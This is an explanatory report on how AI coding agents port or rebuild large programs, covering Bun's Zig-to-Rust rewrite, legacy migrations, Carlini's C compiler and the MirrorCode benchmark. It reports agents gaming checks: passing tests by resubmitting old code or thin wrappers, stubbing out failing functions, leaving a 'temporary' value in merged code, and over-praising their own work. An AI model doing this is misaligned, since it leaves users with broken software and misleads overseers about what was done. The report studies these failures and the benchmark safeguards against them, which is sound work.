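# Partial completion of very large software projects by AI models

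## What it means to finish part of a large software project

AI models can now do software work that would take a skilled programmer weeks or months. Often, most of the resulting program works but some of it does not, so it is hard to call the attempt a success or a failure.

The clearest cases are ports, or migrations, which move working software to another language, platform or framework (ready-made code around which programmers organise an application) while keeping its behaviour. Companies port software because they may still need it long after the technology it was built on is discontinued. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) describes a system for managing shopping malls that has run for more than two decades and serves over 200 clients. It is written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008 and no longer provides with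 security updates.

### What an agent does with a codebase

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a file editor, a command line and a set of tests, until it stops or its budget runs out. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, manages the model's memory and may run many agents at once. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used harnesses.

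Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides an agent's loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. An agent told to fix failing tests might run them, read the error messages, find and edit the relevant files, and run the tests again. The output of each step goes back to the model and affects what it does next. On a long job, the text builds up until it fills the model's context window, the amount it can take in at once. The harness then replaces the older text with a summary, and detailed instructions from early in the job can be lost. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop for an ordinary request ends when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more information, so the agent itself decides whether the work is finished unless someone adds an outside check.

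A test is a small program that runs part of the software on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests suit bug fixing well because at least one test fails before the repair and passes after it, so the agent can use that test to decide when to stop.

Passing tests don't show that a port is finished, because the old program passes them all before the work begins. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent could therefore pass every behavioural test by returning the old program unchanged. It sets two conditions for a finished port. The delivered program must build with the new technology and no longer contain the old one, and it must behave exactly as before. The agent doesn't have to design new features, so the difficulty lies in reproducing everything the old program does.

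Anyone can check the new version against the old program by giving both the same input and comparing the outputs, which is called a reference check. In the experiments that Hong and colleagues ran on 20 open-source projects, each agent started in a sealed environment without internet access. It had the complete original program, the tools for building both versions, an instruction and a time limit of 6 to 30 hours. The agent had to read the code, make a plan, rewrite the program, get it to build and compare the result with the original.

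Ports also tend to change more parts of a program than most bug fixes do. *SCARFBENCH* (Pavuluri, McGinn et al., 2026) contains 204 tasks that involve porting software between three Java frameworks for business applications. The median task requires changing 11 files and 370 lines, and the largest requires changing more than 200 files and 14,000 lines. These changes depend on one another. In one example, three lines of data-access code become 14 in the new framework and need separate configuration files, and a name in the code must match a name in one of those files. A small mistake in one place can prevent the application from starting, or let it start but work incorrectly.

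Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, is at the far end of the scale. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, used up to 64 instances of Claude at once to port Bun's 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026).

### The parts of a web application

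Much of the software that organisations want to port consists of web applications, which people use through a browser. A web application can be divided into five parts, and a customer's visit to an online shop uses most of them.

A *route* connects the address a browser requests to the code that answers it, and a *template* lays out the page. To fill the page with products and prices, the program needs *data access*, the code that reads from and writes to the database. If the customer signs in, pays by card or receives a confirmation email, the program relies on *login and outside services*. These jobs are much the same in every web application, so frameworks help with many of them. MDN's *Server-side web frameworks*, a reference page for web developers, lists routing, database work, user sessions and authorisation, and output formatting among the tasks that frameworks simplify.

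*Business logic* is different because it consists of rules particular to one organisation, such as those for prices, taxes, refunds and permissions, which no framework can supply. Alves and colleagues distinguish these rules from plain data access. On the mall system's screen for types of consumption (water, energy, gas), looking up the name that belongs to a code is a database operation, while refusing a new entry whose code already exists is a rule. In the 12 features they studied, they counted 171 database operations and 160 rules, so rules made up nearly half of what the new version had to reproduce. Some rules are tiny, such as a filter that keeps invalid records out of a list of brands.

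The last part is the *existing data*, meaning the customers, orders and payments that the old system has accumulated. Legacy data migration moves those records into the new system's structure without changing what they mean. Programmers also use "database migration" for a script that creates or alters tables. Panic (2026), in *Using AI to Port a Legacy Laravel CMS to a Modern Architecture*, reports that writing such scripts was the most straightforward phase when his firm ported an exam registration system with AI. These scripts set up the new tables, but someone still has to move the old records into them. Alves and colleagues avoided that job on purpose by letting the new version of the mall software use the old database.

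Dividing a project into parts is more useful for counting what is finished than for building it. Panic's team first planned to port routes, data access and business services in separate steps. It soon found that it could implement none of them in isolation, so it had the agent port everything behind one group of features at a time.

### An invented example: the online shop

Suppose an agent has to port an online shop from PHP to TypeScript. The shop and all its numbers are invented. A skilled programmer would need 400 hours for the job, and 5,000 tests check the result. The agent stops and hands over its work, with the following test results.

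| Part of the shop | What it covers | Human hours | Tests | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes and templates | Product pages, search, basket, account pages | 120 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Data access | Reading and writing products, customers and orders | 80 | 1,500 | 100% |
| Login and outside services | Sign-in, card payments, confirmation emails | 60 | 400 | 95% |
| Business logic | Prices, discounts, tax, refunds, staff permissions | 80 | 90 | 60% |
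| Data migration | Customers, orders and payments from the old shop | 60 | 10 | 0% |

In this example, routes and templates have 25 tests for every hour of human work, business logic has about one, and data migration has one for every six hours. This imbalance is an assumption, based on some tests being much easier to produce than others. A script can visit thousands of pages of the old shop, record what each one returns and turn every recording into a test. Testing a refund rule takes more thought, because someone has to know that the rule exists and then set up an order that triggers it.

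A visitor to the new shop would notice few problems. Every page loads, products appear with their pictures, and nearly everyone can sign in. But the owner could not switch to it, because it would charge some customers the wrong amount and have no reliable record of earlier orders.

### Missing, wrong, or only apparently done

Parts of a project can be missing. For the mall software, Alves and colleagues had an agent (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, in April 2026) port the 12 features in one pass each, with no human feedback. Of the 331 rules and database operations, 100 were not ported correctly. The engineer who maintains the old system checked each of the 100 and found that 94 were missing and only six were implemented badly. In the feature that calculates consumption, for example, the agent had left out the whole procedure for approving meter readings. The old code for all of this was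 in the agent's working folder. One person classified these failures, in two modules of one system, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere.

When an agent leaves a gap, whoever takes over the work needs to know where it is. In the process described in Anthropic's July 2026 guide to large code migrations, translating agents leave a "TODO" comment, with the reason, wherever they cannot port something with confidence, and later agents work through those comments. If an agent leaves no marker, someone has to look for the gaps by comparing the new program with the old one. The engineer on the mall software did this by cataloguing the old code's rules and database operations before the port began and checking the new version against that list afterwards.

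Other parts are present but wrong. Bun passed its entire test suite after the port but still had 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and now did not. Sumner's team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looked identical in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig's `assert`, which checks that a condition holds, runs the code inside it in every version of the program, while Rust's `debug_assert!` is left out of the version users receive, along with any code inside it. Someone comparing the two files line by line could easily miss this.

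Whether work counts as missing or wrong depends on how closely one looks. One feature of the mall software records when mobile devices last synchronised. The old code checked whether a record existed, then either updated it or created a new one. The agent left out the check, and this omission in the code led to wrong data in the database, because the new version created a duplicate every time.

Other parts only look done. In a March 2026 article on harness design, Anthropic describes an agent, also using Claude Opus 4.6, that spent about four hours building a music production program for the browser. The program's record button switched on and off when clicked but captured no sound. Clips of music appeared on the timeline, but at first the user could not drag them. A separate agent found both faults by clicking through the program as a user would. Anthropic kept the two roles apart because,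 according to the article, agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it, even when a person would find it plainly mediocre.

Ports can also be left partly finished. In Panic's project, the agent carried over the email templates but did not connect the code that sends the emails. It also left out a check on who owns each record, so any signed-in exam candidate could have requested another candidate's data by supplying a different identifier. The website always sent the right identifier, so the flaw went unnoticed until a security review of the server.

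A port can also look finished because it passes the tests. Hong and colleagues scored 520 attempts in August 2026, and 30 of them passed every fixed test of behaviour without carrying out the port. Some such submissions are the old code under a new file name, or a thin layer in the new language that passes each request to the old code. Another 252 attempts replaced the old technology but changed the program's behaviour in the process. Building and starting are equally superficial signs of success. With the strongest agent that Pavuluri and colleagues tried on whole applications, again Claude Code with Opus 4.6, 87% of the ports compiled and 40% started, but the success rate on tests of behaviour was 12%.

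A pass rate does not distinguish between these cases. The shop's data migration would score 0% if the agent had written no transfer script, if the script had attached orders to the wrong customers, or if it had run, reported success and copied nothing. Each failure would need a quite different repair and carry a quite different risk of going unnoticed when the shop opened.

The shop raises two questions. The first is why the failures are concentrated in the business logic and the old data, when the same agent passed all 4,500 tests of pages and data access. The second is how such gaps affect measures of how long a task AI can complete. The best known of these is the time horizon, the task length, in skilled-human working time, at which a model's predicted success rate is a chosen value, usually 50%. Estimating it requires scoring each task, and it is far from obvious how to score these 400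 hours of work.

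## How agents complete the routine part of a port

The routine part of the invented shop, its pages and data access, would have taken a programmer 200 hours. Agents did far larger amounts of such work in 2026. In two well-documented cases, Anthropic employees used agents for ports. Jarred Sumner ported Bun, and Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram and now co-leads Anthropic Labs, ported an internal tool. Anthropic turned what the two had learned into a general six-step process in its July 2026 migration guide.

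### Four conditions for routine work

Anthropic gives several reasons why ports suit agents. Four of them are conditions that a piece of work either meets or fails.

The work has to divide into independent units so that many agents can work at once. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, and an agent could translate one without waiting for the others. Cotra (2026) observes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a month of programming splits into separate pieces far more easily than an hour does, so large projects tend to divide well.

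The old code has to serve as the specification, so that an agent can look up what the program should do in every unusual case.

Agents need an automatic way to check their results, such as a test suite, a script that compares outputs, or a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. With such a check, agents can keep working for days without a person reviewing each result.

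Finally, the agent has to be able to tell from each failure what to work on next. A compiler error comes with a file and line number, and a failed test comes with an input and the expected output. Nobody has to plan the list of tasks, because running the check again produces a new one.

The shop's page templates meet all four conditions. Its refund rules meet the second, because the old code contains them. But the shop has so few tests that a missing refund rule may never make one fail, and then no agent gets the job of adding the rule.

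### The judge comes first

Anthropic asks for a judge, a set of checks that can run against both the old program and the new one, before the first of its six steps. An existing test suite often can't do this, because many tests call functions inside the old program that the new one will not have. Anthropic advises having Claude sort the tests into those that use the program only from outside and those that depend on its internal code, then rewrite the outside tests to run against either version. Other agents check that the rewrite hasn't made any test more lenient. The judge should also be tested to confirm that it passes the old program and fails a deliberately broken copy.

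Sumner could skip most of this. Bun runs TypeScript, and its team had written the tests in TypeScript, so the same tests worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux the suite has 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million checks. Krieger had no suite he could reuse this way, so Claude wrote a short script that ran seven real-world scenarios through the old Python tool and the new TypeScript one and compared the results. Krieger treated every difference as a bug.

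### Rules, dependencies and gaps

The first step produces a rulebook, a dependency map and an inventory of gaps.

The rulebook gives the translation for each recurring pattern, so that agents that can't see one another's work make the same choices. Its form depends on whether the new program will keep the old one's structure, which a person has to decide at the outset. Sumner kept the structure, so his rulebook was mostly tables pairing Zig types and idioms with Rust ones. He spent about three hours working out the rules in conversation with Claude, and then eight agents reviewed them, each looking for a different kind of expected failure. The newsletter writer Gergely describes the result as a 600-line file in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* One of its rules forbids Rust's standard modules for files and networking, because Bun handles both itself. Krieger was redesigning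 his tool, so his rulebook was a design document.

The dependency map records which files rely on which others. Agents use it to decide which files to translate first and which to keep in the same batch. Some languages list these relations explicitly. For others, such as Python and C, agents write a script to work them out.

The gap inventory lists whatever the new language requires and the old code leaves unstated. A Zig program must release memory explicitly, and sometimes only a comment records which function should do so. Rust code must make clear to the compiler which part of the program owns each piece of memory. Sumner had agents trace every field of every data structure in Bun, propose how long the field's memory should last, and submit the proposal to two reviewing agents. The resulting table had 2,253 rows, according to *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*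 (michaellady, 2026), an analysis of the project's files that a GitHub user made with AI agents. The translating agents could then look up how long memory should last in their file instead of each deciding it themselves.

Krieger faced a different kind of gap. A Python function accepts any object that has the right methods, and finding out which objects it really receives can mean reading the whole program. In TypeScript, the programmer has to write this down. Krieger had agents look for such gaps after translating, while Sumner made his inventory before translating. Anthropic suggests that some projects will need both steps.

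### A trial, then every file

The second step is to test the rules on a small scale. For Bun, one agent translated three files following the rulebook, a second translated them as an experienced Rust programmer would, and a third turned the differences into new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread across the whole program. Anthropic recommends throwing the trial translations away, since their purpose is to improve the rules.

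This comparison works only if the new program keeps the old structure. For a redesign, Anthropic recommends having reviewing agents look for flaws in the design document, then running the whole migration as a trial and discarding the result. Krieger ran his migration from start to finish three times, revising the rules after the first run, and kept only the third result.

The third step is mass translation. A script works out what remains by checking which translated files are missing, so the work can stop and resume at any point. One agent translates a batch, two others review it for faults, and a fourth applies the corrections. Krieger had 12 agents do the translation using Claude Sonnet, a smaller, cheaper model. Anthropic advises saving the largest models for reviewing and for writing rules.

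Each reviewing agent sees only the changed code, not the translating agent's reasoning, and is told to assume the code is wrong. Sumner gives an example of a bug this caught in code that compiled and looked plausible. The new code passed a pipe, a channel between two programs, to a library that closes pipes a moment later. Rust released the pipe's memory immediately, so the library would have used the memory after it had been released and then released it again.

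At their fastest, the agents on Bun wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet. Sumner had barred them from running the compiler during this step because Rust's compiler takes minutes to run. Krieger's compiler could check a unit of TypeScript in seconds, so he ran it inside every agent's loop.

### Compiling, running and matching behaviour

The last three steps repeat the same cycle. A script runs a check and collects the failures, agents fix them and review one another's fixes, and the script runs the check again.

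In the fourth step, the compiler checks the agents' work. The Zig version of Bun was a single unit, and Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster. Rust does not allow circular dependencies between packages, and the old code had many. After agents removed them, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. By Gergely's account, the agents worked through these package by package in about 12 hours, mostly while Bun's team slept.

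In the fifth step, agents get the program to run. The first goal for Bun was to run a command that prints its version number, but the program crashed as soon as it started. In the sixth step, agents make the new program behave like the old one. The first time Bun's full test system ran on the Rust version, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed, and after another day and a half every test passed on Linux, though Windows took longer. Gergely estimates that the translation took about two of the 11 days, and that getting the result to compile and pass its tests took five or six.

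For Krieger's tool, a separate agent worked on each failing scenario until all seven passed. Claude then wrote a broader test suite and ran it four nights in a row, fixing what broke. These runs found small annoyances that no list of scenarios would have covered.

### Where routine work breaks

Anthropic found that agents translating code can be overly cautious about how much work they take on. To counter this, it emphatically tells them to do more and explains that the compiler will catch mistakes in the next step. Agents leave a TODO comment wherever they still can't translate something.

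An instruction can also backfire. Sumner asked for all of Bun's packages to compile, and some agents replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which compile but do nothing. Others wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both practices stopped within a few hours.

One temporary value remained in the merged code and caused one of the 19 regressions. Bun keeps a list of long file names in blocks, and an agent had set the block size to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment calling the number temporary. The change cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and Bun crashed on real projects that reached that limit. The tests passed because the wrong number did no harm until the list grew long enough. The agents' usual placeholder for blocked work makes the program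 crash if it runs, and michaellady found none of those left in the merged code.

Because all agents follow the same rules, a bad rule produces the same mistake in many files. Anthropic advises adding a sentence to the rulebook and having the agents translate the affected batch again, never patching the files by hand. Sumner fixed faults in the process the same way. Two minutes into the first mass translation, agents were using version-control commands that set aside or erased one another's unfinished work, so he had the instructions rewritten to forbid those commands.

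A rule without an automatic check may have little effect. According to michaellady, Bun's rulebook required a status note at the end of every translated file, but only one file in the merged code has one.

An independent project in early 2026 ran into many of these problems. A programmer who writes as vjeux used Claude Code, running day and night, to port a Pokémon battle simulator from JavaScript to about 100,000 lines of Rust, a language he had never used. He started with a single prompt asking for a line-by-line port. The result compiled, but the agent had "simplified" anything complicated and defined a game move in two incompatible ways in two files. When given a list of tasks, it kept putting off the hard ones.

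He made progress once he imposed more structure. A script copied each JavaScript function into a comment beside its Rust counterpart, because the agent introduced errors even when it was only copying. Another script played the same battle in both versions with the same random numbers and reported where they diverged. Over three weeks the agent fixed hundreds of differences without his help. Of the first 2.4 million battles, 80 still came out differently.

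### The two ports in numbers

Companies charge for models by the token, a word or fragment of a word that a model reads or writes.

| | Bun | Krieger's internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Zig to Rust | Python to TypeScript |
| New code | About 1 million lines added | 165,000 lines |
| Time reported | 11 days | A weekend |
| Model use | 5.9 billion new input tokens and 690 million output tokens, about $165,000 at list prices | 27 million tokens for the main part |
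| Trial | Three files | Two complete runs, both discarded |
| Referee | The existing test suite | Seven scenarios, a comparison of every command's output, and overnight tests |
| Result | Every test passed before the merge, and 19 regressions appeared afterwards | All seven scenarios passed, and Anthropic gives no count of later faults |

The reported times leave out some of the work. Krieger's four nights of testing do not fit into the reported weekend. The 11 days for Bun end when Sumner merged the Rust code as the main version. He wrote that he was not yet confident enough to release it. Claude Code began using it in June, and the first stable release of Bun with the new code came on 20 August (Willison, 2026), more than three months after the merge. That release also contained many new features, so the port explains only part of the wait.

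The Rust code also needed more work after it passed the tests. Sumner chose Rust because its compiler rules out many memory errors, which had been a constant source of bugs in Bun. That protection does not fully cover code marked "unsafe", and about 4% of the Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Most of these blocks are a single line, such as a call to a library written in C. An AI-generated review, Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), counted 13,365 unsafe blocks a week after the merge and estimated that the team could replace about 9,300 with checked code.

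The audit also found functions that were not marked as unsafe but could still cause memory errors. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026) summarises a public bug report about one such function, which could leave the program pointing at memory it had already released. Bun's tests check what the program does, so they would not necessarily reveal either problem.

### How much people contributed, and who is reporting

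The agents wrote the code, but Sumner, who had created Bun, made the main design decisions. He chose to translate everything at once and keep the old structure, partly because he had once ported a similar program by hand. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output and had Claude correct the process when something went wrong. Gergely's list of what a similar project needs includes a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well the port will turn out.

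Agents without this kind of help do much worse. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, nobody corrected the process along the way, and more than half of the 520 attempts failed. The comparison is only rough because the projects and models differ.

Almost all the figures for the two ports come from Anthropic, which sells the model, or from its employees. Sumner discloses this and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The $165,000 is what a customer would have paid, and Gergely points out that Anthropic's own cost was lower. Anthropic's guide says its developers ported ten packages within a month, but it describes only these two.

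Some outside evidence supports the claim that the Bun port works. Willison found the Rust version of Bun inside the Claude Code program that users receive. Prisma, a company that runs software on Bun, repeated a test that had exposed a memory leak. The last Zig version exceeded a 900-megabyte limit after about 96 rounds, while a preview of the Rust version stayed below about 120 megabytes for 4,096 rounds.

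The sharpest criticism comes from Kelley (2026), who created Zig and so has a stake in the matter. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, he asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch the errors in a million lines of unreviewed code when it had missed the many bugs in the Zig version. This is only partly fair, because the port was meant to reproduce the old behaviour, and a suite can detect changes in behaviour even if it misses old bugs. But it can detect changes only in the behaviour it covers, and it missed the 19 regressions. Sumner says he read a lot of the code himself and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. According to michaellady, no second person approved the merge.

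michaellady also notes that the agents used Bun's existing tests as their only standard, and did not record what else the Zig version did in order to compare it with the Rust version. The team adjusted some tests shortly before the merge. One of them expected an error when Bun read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the Rust version needed less memory per level and read the file without trouble. Sumner's statement that the team skipped or deleted no tests is compatible with this, and here the new behaviour was better. Still, someone had to decide that the difference was acceptable.

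Bun is a programming tool with a huge test suite, so its port is weak evidence of how an ordinary business product would fare. Asked in *How Anthropic Builds* (Krieger and swyx, 2026) whether Instagram would be as easy to port, Krieger said he didn't know whether a product would be easier or harder. He suggested using records of what the software does in production as an additional guide. He thought the hardest part was finding a boundary that lets a team move the system gradually instead of replacing it overnight.

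### A compiler with its gaps listed

Anthropic ran a related experiment a few months before the two ports. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust, from scratch and without internet access. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard test suites, and it could build the Linux operating system, several databases and the game Doom.

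The agents had no coordinator. Each one picked the next obvious problem and claimed it by creating a small file, so that no other agent would take it. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. But building Linux was a single task, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this with a new test that used GCC, an established C compiler. The test built a random selection of Linux's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting system failed to run, the fault was in the files that the agents' compiler had built, and splitting those files further could narrow it down. Each agent could then work on a different bug, which restored the first condition, independent units.

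Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and feedback that the agents received. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and drew a similar lesson. According to Willison's summary, Lattner argues that AI is automating implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

Carlini also published what the compiler could not do:

- It can't produce code small enough for an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, where the limit is 32 kilobytes and its output was over 60. It hands that stage to GCC.
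- Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.
- It builds many projects but not all of them, so it can't yet replace an ordinary compiler.
- The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do, even with all its optimisations on and all of GCC's off.
- Its code is reasonable but well below what an expert Rust programmer would write.

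Without this list, someone who saw Linux start on a PC might conclude that the agents' compiler had done all the work. Carlini calls the first item cheating. It resembles the ports in which a thin new layer passes each request to the old code, except that Carlini disclosed the shortcut along with the result.

He tried hard to close several of the gaps but did not fully succeed. Near the end of the project, new features and bug fixes frequently broke existing features, even after he added stricter automatic checks on every change. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

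## Rebuilding whole programs from their behaviour

Carlini's agents could check their compiler against GCC, an existing compiler. MirrorCode, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models), bases its tasks on this kind of check. An agent receives a working program without its source code and must write a new program that behaves exactly the same way.

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, developed MirrorCode with METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. They published first results in April 2026 and the full benchmark in June. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an Epoch AI podcast recorded before the full release, co-author Tom Adamczewski says he wanted to find out whether AI can build any software that people specify precisely enough. He therefore wanted a single kind of task that could grow from ten-line programs to something like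 the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. The largest programs he had at that point were around 100,000 lines.

### What the agent has to work with

MirrorCode's 25 target programs all run from the command line, where a user types a command and the program prints text in reply. They include small Unix utilities, tools for biologists, interpreters (which run code written in a programming language), and encryption and compression programs.

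For each target, the agent gets the documentation, a set of example tests, and a copy of the original program that it can run any number of times. If the documentation of a sorting command doesn't explain what happens when the input file is empty, the agent can run the original on an empty file and copy the result. In a port, it would look for the answer in the old code.

Without the old code, a MirrorCode agent also has to devise a structure for the entire program, according to Epoch AI. Bun's agents could translate one file at a time because the Zig version already had a structure.

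The simple harness gives the agent a command line, a file editor, a tool that scores the current code on the visible tests, and a tool for submitting the finished work. It also condenses older text, so a run can be many times longer than the context window. Adamczewski thinks agents can keep going this long partly because the task specifies the exact text each input should produce, which lets them track their progress well.

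Each target has hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI took some from the original program's own test suite and from real-world data, and wrote others with the help of a language model. A test passes only if the new program prints exactly the same text as the original, including error messages. An attempt solves a MirrorCode task only if it passes every test.

### Shortcuts that the design blocks

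Hong and colleagues found that some agents passed every test of behaviour without doing the port. MirrorCode's developers tried to make such shortcuts useless.

An agent that saw every test could store the expected answers in a table instead of writing a real program. Epoch AI therefore hides an average of 34% of the tests from the agent, and a table of answers fails on those.

An agent could also write a thin layer that passes each command to the original program. To prevent this, Epoch AI copies the agent's code into a separate environment for scoring, where the original is missing. The separate environment also keeps the agent from tampering with the scoring. The agent has no internet access, so it can't download the original's source code or a ready-made library.

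Epoch AI then instructed agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded against the current version. These failed attempts are better evidence that the benchmark resists cheating than a list of precautions would be, although a more capable model might still succeed.

The hidden tests come from the same pool as the visible ones, so they can't reveal faults in behaviour that nobody thought to test, like the 19 regressions in Bun. They also can't rule out memorisation, because a model that saw the original source code in training and can recall it will pass them too.

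### Sizes, languages and budgets

Epoch AI classes ten of the targets as small and 15 as medium or large. The small ones include `uuid`, which generates unique identifiers. Pkl, a configuration language that Apple released in 2024, is among the biggest. It has 61,000 lines, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026).

Line counts are only a rough guide to the work a task involves. Clark lists `qsv_select`, which selects and reorders columns in a data table, at 87,000 lines. That is far more code than the job needs, so the figure probably covers a larger toolkit that the task uses only part of.

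Each task also specifies which of six languages the agent must write in. These include Go, which is widely used, and Ada, which is much rarer and gives models far less code to learn from.

Epoch AI has used two set-ups, one for the paper that accompanied the June release and one for its regularly updated leaderboard.

| | June 2026 paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
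| Languages | All six for small and medium programs | Two per program, usually Go and Ada |
| Budget per attempt | 1 billion tokens, except for large programs | 10 billion tokens |
| Time limit | None | 7 days |

Both budgets are unusually large. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, many software benchmarks allow only about $1 to $10 per task, even when the work would take a person weeks. An agent that fails on such a budget may just have run out of money.

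On the leaderboard, each model attempts each of the 15 programs three times in each of two languages, for a total of 90 attempts. Its score is the share of those attempts that pass every test. A model could score about 50% by always succeeding in Go and never in Ada, or by always solving about half the programs and never solving the rest. Epoch AI warns against comparing these scores directly with those in the paper, which include the ten small programs.

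### gotree, one test short

Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a toolkit for phylogenetic trees, the branching diagrams that show how species descend from common ancestors. It has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Clark, quoting the paper, reports that both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rebuilt gotree in several languages, for $100 to $400.

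Epoch AI estimates that an engineer working without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Even 2 weeks, or 80 hours of work at 40 hours a week, is more than five times as long as the agent took. But nobody has timed a person on the task, and Adamczewski says in the podcast that MirrorCode's estimates of human time are guesses without data behind them. The highest estimate for gotree is more than eight times the lowest. Any time horizon calculated from such tasks is therefore uncertain too.

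No model had solved gotree under MirrorCode's scoring rule. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, or 99.95%. The test they failed covers an unusual case in a little-used command that changes the dates attached to a tree. Epoch AI considers this result near-perfect and says these versions cover essentially all the functions in the task, but MirrorCode scores them as failures, the same as a program that does not start.

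For most purposes the first description is more informative. A biologist who never edits dates would probably notice no difference, and an engineer who took over the code would know which test to look at. The advantage of the strict rule is that nobody has to decide which tests matter.

### How far the agents got

*An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, gives the solve rates at the June release as 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All three models now have successors, so these figures do not show what AI can do now. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models a year before the release would have scored about 30% and solved only simpler programs, such as one that prints a calendar.

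Solve rates fall steeply as programs get larger. The Decoder reports that all the tested models could reliably rebuild small programs such as `uuid`, but that none solved any of the large ones.

The easiest programs therefore contribute a lot to the overall scores. If every program counts equally, ten small programs solved every time would supply 40 of Opus 4.7's 56 percentage points. The remaining 16 points would equal four of the other 15 programs, or about 27%. This calculation is rough, because the paper's mix of languages may give some programs more weight than others. With the same equal weighting, Gemini's 32% equals eight programs, so it can't have solved all ten small ones every time.

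The results look better if one successful run by any model is enough. According to Clark, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run. Another four, which must include gotree, had a run that passed more than 99% of the tests. No run did that well on the remaining four. Since only ten of the programs are small, at least seven of the 17 with a perfect run were medium or large.

Clark names three programs that agents found especially hard: a mathematics package, a library that authenticates email, and, hardest of all, ruff, which checks Python code against style rules and reformats it. Such a checker has many separate rules, each with its own exceptions and its own user message, and one wrong word in a message fails a test. This may be part of why agents struggled with it. If so, the difficulty resembles that of the refund rules in the invented shop, where the number of particular cases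 matters more than the amount of code.

Program size is not decisive either. The paper, as quoted by Clark, lists Pkl among the programs that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt, although Pkl is nearly four times as long as gotree. This seems to conflict with The Decoder's report that no model solved a large program. Both can be right if Epoch AI classes Pkl as medium, or if it counts Pkl as rebuilt because almost every test passed, as with gotree.

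### How the unfinished attempts ended

Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests, according to The Decoder, so most produced a working program with some wrong behaviour.

An attempt can end when the agent submits its work or when the budget runs out. In the April experiments, the budget often limited progress on harder programs. Epoch AI's summary, reprinted in Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026), says that agents were still making progress when they reached their token limits, and that Claude Opus 4.6 would plausibly have solved Pkl with more tokens. Opus 4.7 later rebuilt Pkl, which fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it, because the model had also changed.

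The other kind of ending is harder for an agent to avoid. Once its program passes every visible test, the scoring tool shows nothing left to fix, so the agent may submit too early, while hidden tests would still fail. It can find those failures only by thinking of more inputs and comparing its program with the original on them.

Poor structure could also end an attempt. Carlini stopped work on his compiler when new features kept breaking old ones, and an agent that designs a program while still discovering what the program does could reach the same point. A larger budget would then help less than the April results suggest. The summary's finding that agents were still progressing is some evidence that they had not yet reached that point, at least with Opus 4.6 and the programs it attempted.

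The longest run that Epoch AI has publicised lasted 19 days with no human involvement and cost $2,600. That is more than 30 times as long as the gotree run and about ten times the cost. Epoch AI gives these figures to show how much it was willing to spend, and does not say in its announcement whether the agent succeeded. The task was one of the largest, and The Decoder reports that every model failed on those, so the agent probably did not pass every test. Under the leaderboard's rules, the run would have ended after seven days.

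Mercor, a company that publishes AI evaluations, runs the *ProgramBench* leaderboard, which also asks agents to rebuild programs from a runnable copy and its documentation. Its 100 public tasks range from small command-line tools to the video processor FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the language PHP. The highest score listed is 4.3%. The models and budgets may differ from MirrorCode's, so the choice of programs may not explain the whole gap. Still, having an exact reference to copy evidently doesn't make every program easy to rebuild.

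### Whether the models remembered the programs

The targets are open-source programs, so the models have probably seen their code in training. A model that recalled gotree's source could reproduce it, which would be little evidence that it could build something unfamiliar.

Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation and compared the findings with the agents' results. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but can't rule out that memorisation helped. It expects similar performance on code the models have never seen.

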